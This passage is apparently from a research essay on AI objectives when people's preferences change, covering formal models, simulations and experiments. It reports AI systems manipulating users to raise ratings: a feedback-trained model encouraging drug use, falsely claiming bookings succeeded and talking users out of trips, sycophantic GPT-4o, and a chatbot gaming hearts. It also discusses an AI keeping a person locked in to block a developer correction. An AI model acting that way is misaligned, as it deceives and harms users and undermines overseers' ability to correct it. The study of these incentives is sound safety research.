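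People's preferences about what to want settle some cases. Voorhoeve describes a hedonist who plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant and then comes to prefer steak. Throughout, she ranks combinations of meals and tastes by the pleasure they would give her, so she has a fixed standard for comparing eating fish when she prefers fish with eating steak when she prefers steak. Anyone whose tastes change also has a fixed standard if their view of which tastes are worth having stays the same, but in Paul's case that view changes.

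Voorhoeve asks how a society with many conceptions of the good life should measure welfare for purposes of justice. His alternative is a list of goods that people with different values can all recognize, including health, leisure, wealth, time with family and friends, success in one's main endeavours, and whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. Support for Paul's art would count towards his welfare even if he could be more satisfied as a banker. But because the list would use the same weights for everyone, the banker's extra wealth would also count towards Paul's welfare, whether or not he cared about money.

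## AI objectives fixed to the preferences people start with

Suppose an AI system gives career advice to Paul, the struggling artist. It could help him remain an artist or gradually turn him into a satisfied banker, so its designers have to decide whether to score the result by the artist's preferences or the banker's. If they use the preferences Paul has when the system starts work, the system can't raise its score just by making him easier to please. Carroll and colleagues show that this objective is still not reliably safe, because a system that has it can prevent people from changing and can also turn them into people who hate what it has done for them.

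### A decision process with changing preferences

AI researchers often model decisions made over time as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function, which never changes in the standard version, scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

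Carroll and colleagues let it change, and let the AI change it. Their model has five parts.

| Part | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **States** | s | How things are in the world outside the person |
| **Cognitive states** | θ | Whatever in the person affects how they score things |
| **Actions** | a | What the AI can do |
| **Transition rule** | T(s′, θ′ \| s, θ, a) | The probability that the next states will be s′ and θ′, given the present ones and the action |
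| **Reward functions** | R_θ(s, a, s′) | The score that the person in cognitive state θ gives to a step from s to s′ by action a |

The transition rule covers both the person's cognitive state θ and the world state s, so an action can change the person as well as the world. The reward function for each cognitive state can score any step, including steps where the person is in a different one. Each reward function therefore works like a row of the attitude matrix, in which one self judges every period.

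A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues think of R_θ as whatever the best available learning method would infer from a person's feedback in that state. Since current methods don't cleanly separate what people want from what they believe or how tired they are, a change in the reward function may not reflect a change in what the person wants for its own sake.

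A policy is best by the standards of θ if it has the highest expected total when R_θ scores every step. Two selves can give different scores and still agree on the best policy. If Alice rates salad 10 and a burger 5 today, and 6 and 4 next year, her assistant should order salad either way. The difficulty arises when no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, a case Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous.

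A single reward function that treats the person's cognitive state as part of the state of the world would not avoid the problem, because someone would still have to decide which self's score to enter for each step.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his ordinary self at the next step, whatever he was before. His two selves score the actions like this:

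| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary Bob** | 10 | −100 |
| **Conspiracist Bob** | −100 | 100 |

Ordinary Bob never wants to be shown this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while conspiracist Bob always wants to be shown it, even if he stops being one. The best policy is always to do nothing according to ordinary Bob's preferences, and always to show the material according to conspiracist Bob's, so the case is normatively ambiguous. As with the philosopher and the fiddler, each version of Bob prefers the option that would produce him.

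Most readers will side with ordinary Bob, but we can't explain why from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she favours the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Here many people would side with the self that the AI brings about, although others would call the nudging paternalistic.

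If ordinary Bob and energetic Diana are the right judges, no formula that uses only the reward numbers and the transition rule can choose correctly in both cases. One could reply that the model leaves out what distinguishes the cases, such as whether the AI changes the person by misleading them. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the cases, but doubt that designers could capture everything relevant in practice.

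### Scoring every step by the starting preferences

Initial evaluation uses the reward function the person has at the start, R_θ₀, for every step:

U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ₀(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H)

Here H is the number of steps the AI plans for. The states and actions vary from term to term, but every term evaluates them using the person's initial preferences.

Suppose Bob starts as his ordinary self and the AI plans for ten steps. Doing nothing throughout scores 10 × 10 = 100. Showing him conspiracy theories once lowers the total to 9 × 10 − 100 = −10. The AI therefore leaves him alone, as its designers would hope.

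Now suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts. Showing him conspiracy videos at every step scores 10 × 100 = 1,000, and each step the AI does nothing lowers the total by 200. So the AI keeps showing them, although Bob would return to his ordinary self after one step if it stopped. If he recovers anyway, he will rate the next conspiracy video at −100, but the objective still uses the 100 from his starting preferences, so the AI shows him the video and turns him back into a conspiracy theorist.

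This is an example of lock-in, a term Carroll and colleagues adapt from discussions of advanced AI fixing the values of whole societies. They apply it to a single person whom a system unnaturally keeps in one frame of mind.

Designers might try to avoid this by learning Bob's preferences before any conspiracy theorist influences him, but they can only learn from people as they are at the time. A therapy chatbot might learn a client's preferences while the client approves of unhealthy patterns of thought. If developers then train it to maximize a reward function learned from those preferences over long conversations, it may encourage those patterns even though the client would later have questioned them. Learning a reward function first and then optimizing it is a common way to train AI systems, and on one interpretation it amounts to initial evaluation.

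In Bob's case, the AI scores points for showing him the videos, which happen to keep him a conspiracy theorist. It gains nothing from his being one. Lock-in can also arise because people act on their preferences, as in an example based on the video game *Overcooked*. A player and a robot make soup together by putting onions in pots and carrying finished soups to a counter on plates. Each soup earns 25 points. The player also gets up to 1 extra point for each onion or plate they deliver, depending on how much they enjoy that job, and doing a job makes them enjoy it more.

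Suppose the player at first enjoys only delivering plates. While exploring the kitchen, they notice that they could easily drop an onion in a pot on their way back. If they do, they will come to like both jobs equally and may want to spend more time on onions. The starting reward function gives no extra points for onions, so the robot has an incentive to block the player's way, even when adding the onion would help the team. Stopping the player from discovering that they like something else is the surest way to keep them delivering plates, which is all the robot needs from them.

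### How present preferences become past ones

Initial evaluation gives full weight to the preferences a person has when an AI starts work. A year later, it still gives them full weight, even if the person now wants something else. An assistant that learned its ten-year-old owner's taste for rock would book a rock band for their fiftieth birthday, even if they had long preferred easy listening. The Present-aim Theory differs because it holds that a person's reasons change as their aims do.

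Initial evaluation therefore favours past desires more than philosophers who defend those desires do. Pettigrew thinks people are sometimes obliged to give their past selves some weight in a decision, whereas initial evaluation gives later selves no weight.

The model also can't represent a desire that a person wants fulfilled only if they still have it, such as a wish to swim when the Moon rises if they still want to then. R_θ₀ scores each step based on the outside world and the AI's action, not the person's cognitive state at that step. If the person loses interest and nothing in the outside world shows it, the AI will still take them swimming. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that their reward functions can't directly express what people want to want, and suggest allowing reward functions to score changes from one reward function to another.

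Asking people again from time to time may not solve this. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone the AI has locked in may just repeat the preference the AI has been maintaining. If developers ask Bob again after ten steps of conspiracy videos, he will say he wants more.

Adding some chance to the example shows how weak the remedy is. Suppose each time the AI shows Bob a video, there is a 1 percent chance he becomes his ordinary self anyway. If the developers relearn his preferences every ten steps, each attempt has only a 1 percent chance of finding ordinary Bob. On average, it will take 100 attempts, or 1,000 steps, before the AI learns to leave him alone. Relearning them at every step would cut this to 100 steps, but without the AI he would recover in one.

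Relearning a preference works better when the AI has little effect on it. An assistant that orders groceries can ask every month whether its owner still likes grapes, and the answer will mostly reflect the owner's own taste.

### Protecting a reward function and protecting a person

Researchers had a good reason to be interested in objectives that judge the future by today's reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines a different danger, that an AI might interfere with the program that scores it. One approach it explores is current reward function (current-RF) optimization, in which the AI judges its plans by the reward function it has now, not by whatever function it would have after carrying them out.

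The running example is a grid containing three rocks and one diamond. The AI earns a point for each diamond it brings to a goal area and loses a point for each rock. If it could rewrite this rule so that each rock earned a point, it could score 3 by bringing all the rocks, but the same plan scores −3 under the original rule. An AI that judges the plan by its current rule therefore has no reason to rewrite that rule.

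Carroll and colleagues list this work among those that use something similar to initial evaluation, which offers real but narrow protection. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. When R_θ₀ scores everything, a change in how Bob rates conspiracy videos can't by itself increase the AI's reward, since his new ratings don't count. But an action that scores well can still change him as a side effect. If he acts differently afterward, the AI may gain or lose from what he does, as the robot does in the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues define incentives to influence people more broadly, to include side effects. They say an incentive exists whenever every best policy makes a person's preferences develop differently from how they would if the AI did nothing.

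Whether an AI should leave its reward function unchanged also depends on what the function represents. If it is a program that describes a task, nobody objects to the AI leaving it alone. But a person's preferences are not fixed in advance by someone else, and people may have good reasons to change them.

Even for programs, leaving the function alone isn't enough, because developers may need to correct it. Everitt and colleagues count preventing such updates as a form of tampering. An AI may have a reason to prevent an update if it foresees the update and judges the future by its current function. Suppose Bob's AI knows that at step ten the developers will ask him what he wants. If he is his ordinary self then, they will tell the AI to do nothing from that point on, which scores −100 a step by its current function. The AI then has an extra reason to make sure he is a conspiracy theorist when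 they ask. Relearning can therefore give the AI a new motive for lock-in, unless it plans as though the update will never come.

### The poet who hates poetry

An AI that evaluates outcomes by a person's initial preferences may still change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's story of the man who once wanted to be a poet. In their version, Derek still wants to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he isn't doing anything about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but if he became a poet, he would find that he hated it.

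Derek's starting preferences favour poetry, so under initial evaluation the assistant pushes him into it and then keeps encouraging him. By the preferences he now has, each step of this life scores −10, or −1,000 over a hundred steps. Changing the −10 to −10,000 wouldn't change the assistant's behaviour, because its objective doesn't include that number. The result can therefore be arbitrarily bad by the person's later standards.

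Derek may not have wanted anyone to keep urging him to be a poet after he had tried the life and come to hate it, and a friend who had encouraged him would normally stop at that point. Some readers will think the assistant does right by him, since he wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, but he knew about the unhappiness only as a possibility.

Derek's preferences change as a side effect of getting him what he wanted. In an appendix example, which Carroll and colleagues admit is less plausible, the AI changes a person's preferences in order to get him what he originally wanted. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three, and then he drinks two.

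| | Charlie drinks | Score by his starting preferences | Score by the preferences he then has |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI does nothing** | 1 unit | −1 | −1 |
| **AI makes him anxious** | 2 units | 0 | −5 |

The AI makes Charlie anxious because the result meets his goal by his starting preferences. He is now worried about his health and disappointed that he isn't drinking three units. The AI changes what he wants to change what he does; its objective doesn't reward anxiety itself. So an objective that ignores people's later ratings doesn't ensure that an AI will leave their preferences alone.

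Choosing a wiser judge than the starting self would not remove this problem. Carroll and colleagues note that the same thing can happen with any single fixed reward function, because the surest way to satisfy one self's preferences may be to give the person different ones. Evaluating each step by the person's preferences at the time would leave Derek alone, but with the numbers in Bob's example, it would reward turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

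### How quickly a record of preferences goes out of date

If people's preferences hardly changed, freezing them would do little harm. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much moral judgements shift over up to two weeks. They asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many dependent children they had, how many years of life they stood to gain and how much they drank before they became ill.

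Each session contained 60 such choices. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients and the facts reordered so that people wouldn't recognize them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions.

When people faced the same choice repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the choice. For someone who completed all five sessions and saw each repeated pair ten times, 20 percent means two of the ten answers. People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly divided.

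People can change their answer to a close question without changing their values, so Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They then checked how often a person's models from different sessions predicted the same choice in 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement, corrected for chance, fell as the time between sessions grew. This is better evidence of a real shift, because carelessness alone should cause about as much disagreement between sessions a day apart as between sessions a week apart.

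The shifts also made people harder to predict. Models trained on the answers of participants who were unstable on both measures had error rates 5 to 16 percent higher than models trained on the answers of those who were stable on both, and the error rates for the unstable group rose over time.

The study doesn't show that an AI should always follow a person's latest answer. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts over the sessions, which could mean that they had learned what mattered to them or that they were bored. Others seemed to vary at random. An AI that updated after every answer would partly be tracking tiredness, while one that never updated would miss the changes of mind. Keswani and colleagues think that how an AI should respond depends on why a person changed, and that you can't tell this from a record of choices.

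The participants were also judging hypothetical strangers, and nothing in their own lives depended on the result. Two weeks is short compared with the decades in Brandt's and Parfit's cases, so we can infer little from the figures about how much someone's ideals may change between the ages of twenty and seventy.

### A simulated population with assistants that lag behind

Nobody has yet observed a whole society using AI assistants that hold on to its old values, so *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates one. The default population has 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. A list of 60 numbers represents each person's values. A similar list represents the values that would best suit current social conditions, which drift over time or suddenly jump.

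At every step, four things change a person's values: small random variation, the values of their neighbours, what they learn from their surroundings, and their assistant. The assistant has its own record of the person's values, M, which it updates towards their actual values, V:

new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

A λ of 0 means the record never changes, and a λ of 1 means it matches the person's values at the previous step. The assistant also pulls the person's values (V) towards its record (M) by α × (M − V). Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in the model it measures how much the assistant influences its user. Unlike the AI in Bob's example, these assistants don't plan ahead. They hold back changes in people's values just by reflecting their earlier values to them.

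In the equations for a single user, when conditions drift steadily in one direction, the person ends up (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w) steps behind, where w is the speed at which they learn from their surroundings. With the default w of 0.05, this lag is 20 × (α + λ) ÷ λ steps.

| Assistant's influence (α) | Speed of its updates (λ) | How far behind the person is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps |
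| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps |

The default assistant, in the second row, doubles the lag even though it never stops learning. Faster updates shorten the lag a great deal, but it stays above 20 as long as the assistant has any influence.

Initial evaluation corresponds most closely to a λ of 0, where the person's values never fully catch up with changed conditions. If conditions jump once and then stay constant, the person's values move only w ÷ (α + w) of the way to the new ones, which is a third of the way when α is 0.1 and an eleventh when α is 0.5.

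In one simulation, after a large jump at step 30 of 150, people whose assistants had an α of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had an α of 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using them heavily. In the model, people use an assistant less when its record differs from their own values, so they get no warning when both are out of date together. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

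"Trap" may be too strong a word for this result, because the paper also proves that the effects of a shock eventually die away if λ is above 0 and conditions stop changing. With an α of 0.5 and the default settings, its equations imply that the remaining gap halves about every 90 steps. The simulation ended 120 steps after the jump, so some of what looks like permanent lock-in is probably slow recovery.

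Delay could still do lasting harm if institutions follow the public. In an extension of the model, social conditions are drawn towards people's average values. If this pull is as strong as people's learning, then even when assistants have no influence, society changes at half the speed it otherwise would. With the default assistant it changes at a third of that speed, and with an α of 0.5 at a seventh.

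Tomašev and colleagues propose that assistants should reduce their influence, and update faster, when their users' values lag behind current conditions. In the simulation, this lets people move on from their old values. But the assistant has to know how large the lag is, and nobody can measure this directly in real life. They say designers would need some indirect measure.

The simulation also assumes that the new values are always better, so any pull towards the past counts as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some shifts are harmful, such as the erosion of support for human rights, and that an assistant that held people to their earlier values might then protect them. An assistant that resists every change would have kept ordinary Bob from adopting the conspiracy theories and conspiracist Bob from giving them up.

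## AI objectives that reward creating new preferences

An AI that judges everything by a person's initial preferences can't adapt when that person changes their mind. Designers could instead score each step by the preferences the person has at that step, or score the whole period by the preferences they end up with. Both objectives allow preferences to change, but they also let an AI raise its score by changing those preferences itself.

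### Real-time evaluation

Real-time evaluation adds up the scores the person gives to each step at the time:

U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_H₋₁(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H)

The only difference from initial evaluation is that the objective now uses the person's current cognitive state, θ, at each step. As with diagonalism, the person judges each moment by the preferences they have at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems come close to this objective when developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The reward at each step is usually engagement, such as a click, and a click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

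If Bob starts as his ordinary self, the first conspiracy video scores −100. Every later one scores 100, because by then Bob is a conspiracist and his new preferences determine the score. Over H steps, showing him a conspiracy video at every step scores 100H − 200 in total, while leaving him alone scores 10H.

| Steps the AI plans for | Do nothing throughout | Show videos throughout |
|---|---|---|
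| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The AI therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. It then keeps him that way, because he would rate a step without videos at −100. Real-time evaluation can also produce lock-in, once the AI has created a preference that its objective rewards it for keeping.

A stronger objection from ordinary Bob would only delay this. If he rated the first video at −1,000, showing the videos would still earn more total reward than not showing them at horizons of 13 steps or more. Arguably, his rating should grow with the horizon, since he objects to spending all that time as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that conspiracist Bob could then raise his own ratings, and the two could keep escalating forever. But ordinary Bob doesn't need to exaggerate, because he already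 rates all ten steps of videos at −100 each, or −1,000 in total. Real-time evaluation counts only the first of those ratings.

The objective can even reward a change that both selves oppose. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the AI can either influence someone or do nothing, and the person returns to their original self whenever the AI does nothing.

| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
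| **Original self** | 5 | 0 |
| **New self** | 25 | 20 |

Each self would rather the AI did nothing. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 50, but influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, so the AI influences the person.

Bykvist's diagonal gave a similar result, favouring country life over the city against the wishes of both selves. He accepted it, while Carroll and colleagues see it as a reason to distrust the objective. They disagree partly about whether a score of 20 from one self really means more than a 5 from another. Even if Bykvist is right about what is good for a person, the objective could still be unsafe, because an AI learns these scores from signals such as clicks and ratings. An AI that made someone click more often on everything would raise its score whether or not their life had improved.

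The objective tends to favour desires that can earn more points. In the *Overcooked* kitchen, each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who enjoys delivering onions can earn up to three extra points per soup, while a player who enjoys delivering plates can earn one. If the player starts out liking only plates, the robot has an incentive to block the plates until the player gives in, starts delivering onions and comes to enjoy it.

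### Final evaluation

Final evaluation waits until the last step and scores everything by the preferences the person has then:

U = R_θ_H(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ_H(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_H(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H)

This is appealing because people often understand a period of their life better in hindsight, but it lets the AI choose which preferences are used to judge its actions. Even an AI that plans only one step ahead would show Bob a video, because a single video turns him into someone who rates it at 100, while leaving him alone scores 10. Over ten steps the totals are 1,000 and 100. Ordinary Bob's rating of −100 isn't counted, so the result would be the same if it were −1,000,000. An AI with this objective acts on the reasoning Harman criticised, that people should do whatever they will later be glad they did.

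Carroll and colleagues compare final evaluation with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models. People read a model's responses and choose the better one, and developers train the model to produce responses people would choose. Because people judge a response after reading it, a model can do well by winning them over with flattery or a confident tone, as well as by answering better. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat stretched, because it treats a reader's preferences as changing with each word. A reader who warms to a flattering answer has also changed far less than Bob.

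### A theorem about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that generalizes Bob's case. It covers real-time evaluation in a simple kind of world with finitely many states, where each action's outcome is certain. The person starts with one reward function and can acquire only one other. Taking a particular action in a particular state permanently gives them the new one.

The theorem compares policies by their long-run averages. A policy's long-run average is the value that its average real-time score over h steps approaches as h grows. If some policy gives a higher long-run average after the person changes than the best policy can give without the change, then every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough.

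The proof compares a fixed loss with a gain that keeps growing. The AI may lose points during the steps it takes to change the person, but the loss stops once the change is complete. After that, the AI gains a little on average at every step. As the number of steps grows, the initial loss per step shrinks towards zero, so the plan has the same long-run average as the period after the change. It eventually overtakes any policy that leaves the person alone, and because the world is finite, one horizon is long enough for it to overtake all of them.

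Over a long enough horizon, an AI can increase its total score by changing someone's preferences even if the gain per step is tiny. Suppose someone normally scores each step at 10. An AI would need 50 steps to change their preferences, and they would score each of those steps at −1,000. Afterwards they would score each step at 11. The AI loses 50 × 1,010 = 50,500 points and then gains one point per step, so the change raises the total score if the horizon is longer than 50,550 steps. For a system that acts once a minute, that is about five weeks.

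The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. It doesn't strictly cover Bob, who recovers as soon as the AI stops influencing him, though the AI can get the same benefit by never stopping. Real people have more than two sets of preferences, and attempts to influence them often fail. The theorem also assumes that distant steps count in full. If each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, later gains have a limit and may never make up for the earlier loss. An AI that planned indefinitely in this way would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist only if that fraction were above 0.55.

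The theorem also does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. A tutor that spends a dull month teaching someone to read music satisfies the same condition if the lessons give that person a lasting love of playing.

### Why a short horizon is not a cure

If planning far ahead encourages an AI to influence people's preferences, designers might make it plan only one step ahead. That would protect ordinary Bob under real-time evaluation. But some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately and cause harm later, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with clickbait.

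To put numbers on their example, suppose a user who trusts a news feed scores clickbait at 8 and ordinary news at 5. After one piece of clickbait, they become disillusioned and score everything at 1. A system that plans one step ahead picks clickbait for the higher score. Over ten steps it totals 8 + 9 × 1 = 17, while ordinary news throughout would have totaled 50. A system that plans all ten steps shows news for nine and clickbait on the last, for a total of 53, because no later steps remain for the lost trust to affect.

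According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to make its users addicted, since addiction takes more than one recommendation to create.

Sometimes influencing a person scores higher only over intermediate horizons. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed cases, doing nothing scores 1 per step. Influencing the person scores −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on as the new enthusiasm wears off. Influence therefore has the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. To choose a safe horizon, a designer would have to know how quickly the enthusiasm fades, and a horizon that is safe for one enthusiasm may not be safe for another.

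It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, but it aimed to maximize how long the user would keep watching in that session. That time depends partly on later recommendations, so each prediction takes them into account. When developers repeatedly retrain such a system on its own results, each version improves on the last. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, and users and videos don't change in the meantime, the system ends up choosing the same videos as one that plans the whole session.

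### Adding up every self's scores

Real-time and final evaluation both ignore most of what a person's earlier selves think. A whole-life total, the temporally neutral option, adds up every cell of the attitude matrix. This might seem to protect people from influence, because it counts their original selves' attitudes toward the whole life.

The following example shows that it doesn't. A life has ten periods, with one self in each, and every self scores all ten periods. An AI can supply either A or B in each period. The person starts by wanting A, but the AI can make them want B from period three onwards.

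| | Score for a period with A | Score for a period with B |
|---|---|---|
| **Old self** | 5 | 0 |
| **New self** | 0 | 8 |

If the AI leaves the person's desire alone and supplies A throughout, ten selves each score ten periods at 5, for a total of 500. If it induces the new desire and supplies B throughout, the two old selves contribute nothing, but the eight new selves each score ten periods at 8, for a total of 640. The AI therefore changes what the person wants. It also supplies B in the first two periods, while the person still wants A, because the eight new selves will approve of it.

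The next table compares the best plan under each objective, with the same numbers.

| Objective | Keep the old desire | Induce the new one | Inducing pays if the new score for B is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Initial** | 50 | 50 | Never |
| **Real-time** | 50 | 10 + 64 = 74 | 5 |
| **Final** | 50 | 80 | 5 |
| **Whole-life** | 500 | 640 | 6.25 |

Under the whole-life total, inducing the new desire raises the total only if that desire is at least a quarter stronger than the old one. This gives the person some protection, but less the earlier the AI acts. If the AI could induce the new desire only from period six, the score for B would have to be above 10, and if only from period nine, above 25. The objective therefore rewards changing people while they are young, when the new selves will outnumber the old ones by the widest margin.

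Strong objections count here, unlike under final evaluation. If the old self scored B at −7 instead of 0, the second plan would lose 2 × 10 × 7 = 140 points and only tie with the first. But the AI could overcome the objection by inducing a stronger desire. With a new score of 10 for B, the second plan would total 800 − 140 = 660.

Bricker's average ranks the plans in the same order because it divides both totals by the same number. Pettigrew's weights could raise the threshold by counting selves less when their values differ from the present self's. But as long as the new selves have any weight, a strong enough new desire will outweigh the old one.

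### Experiments with simulated users

The early experiments on these incentives used simulated people, partly because researchers can look up exactly what a simulated person wants. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) modelled each user's tastes as a point on a circle. At each of ten steps, a recommender offered several items and the user chose one. Users' tastes gradually shifted towards those they expected the recommender to serve well. Users also chose more predictably when their tastes were in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their tastes there.

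One recommender optimized for engagement at the next step, and another for engagement over the whole sequence. The 2022 study then used three methods to score the items users had chosen and averaged the totals over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Preferences used for scoring | Next-step recommender | Long-term recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
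| Those they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender earned 31 percent more engagement, but its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by the users' starting preferences. It moved users with similar tastes to a single spot on the circle. The next-step recommender moved them in the same direction, but not as far. When the researchers trained the long-term recommender to do well on all three measures, engagement fell to 5.28 and the score by starting preferences rose to 6.21.

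Carroll and colleagues chose their 2022 set-up so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change users' preferences. The result shows that ordinary training can find a strategy for doing this, but not how often real users' tastes would change in this way.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues did a similar test with a language model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The conversations lasted one or two turns and started from about 128,000 prompts covering therapy, travel bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions.

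Within a few rounds the model was doing harmful things to get good ratings. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and it left out the drawbacks of actions other users were unsure about. In one version of the therapy task, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

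The booking task comes closest to replacing a desire instead of satisfying it. The booking tool always failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the failure. So the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who no longer wanted the trip could still give a good rating. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the false claims stopped, but the model turned to discouraging users from booking.

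Most of the other behaviour exploited preferences and blind spots that the simulated users already had, so it is weak evidence about lasting changes in what people want. The experiment also provides little evidence about the theorem. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour, but they thought their training method was too unstable at that length. The results support the point about short horizons, since one or two turns were enough to produce harmful behaviour.

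### What companies and researchers have seen since

In April 2025, something similar happened in ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that made it validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

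This is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a deployed model more flattering. It is much weaker evidence about users' preferences, because the update was available for only a few days.

Meta ran a more controlled test, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to predict which responses users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark with a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving this prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

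| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28 percent increase only raised them from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 responses. The chatbot became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 4 percent at the lower weight and 16 percent at the higher one. Users already had a habit of leaving a heart at the end of a conversation, and the version with the highest weight learned to exploit it by sometimes saying goodbye for no reason. Han and colleagues measured reactions but did not test whether the chatbot changed what its users wanted.

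Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 participants talk to AI assistants with various opinions. People preferred the assistants that agreed with them, and found them more trustworthy and competent. An AI trained to get good ratings could therefore learn to adopt its user's opinions, as the flattering models did. It could also learn to persuade the user of its own opinions, and a rating at the end of the conversation would not show which had happened.

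Researchers have also argued for years that recommender systems shape people's preferences as well as responding to them, and *Tailored to you* (2026) reviews some of this work. But almost anything that people watch or read can change their tastes. To show that an objective was responsible, a company would have to randomly assign users to systems with different objectives, and measure what they wanted beforehand and several months later. None of the studies of deployed systems described here did this. Outsiders also know little about what companies are aiming for. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook updated into 2026, notes that published research has hardly explored how developers train a chatbot's character, including how they might use it to increase engagement.

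Developers are getting better tools for predicting how users will respond. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated user built from the records of 2.5 million people on a real platform. The simulator predicts a person's reaction to the next item from their previous 150 interactions. Training against it could make it easier to optimize engagement over many steps, a setting in which Williams and colleagues' method became unstable.

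If an AI changed what its users wanted, their ratings might not reveal it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an assistant that tailored its advice to participants' personal context changed their behaviour without new evidence. These participants reported feeling more influenced, but the researchers found no other change in how they rated the AI. A developer who measured only user satisfaction would have missed the effect.

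## AI objectives designed to avoid shaping preferences

User ratings may not show that an AI has changed what people want, so designers could look for an objective that gives the AI no incentive to change their preferences. Several proposals start from the question of how people would have developed without the AI.

### The do-nothing baseline

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a policy under which the AI always does nothing. They call the way a person's reward functions would develop under that policy the person's natural evolution. An AI influences someone if it makes any course of development more or less likely than it would be if the AI did nothing. Ordinary Bob would stay as he is under the do-nothing policy, so even one conspiracy video counts as influence.

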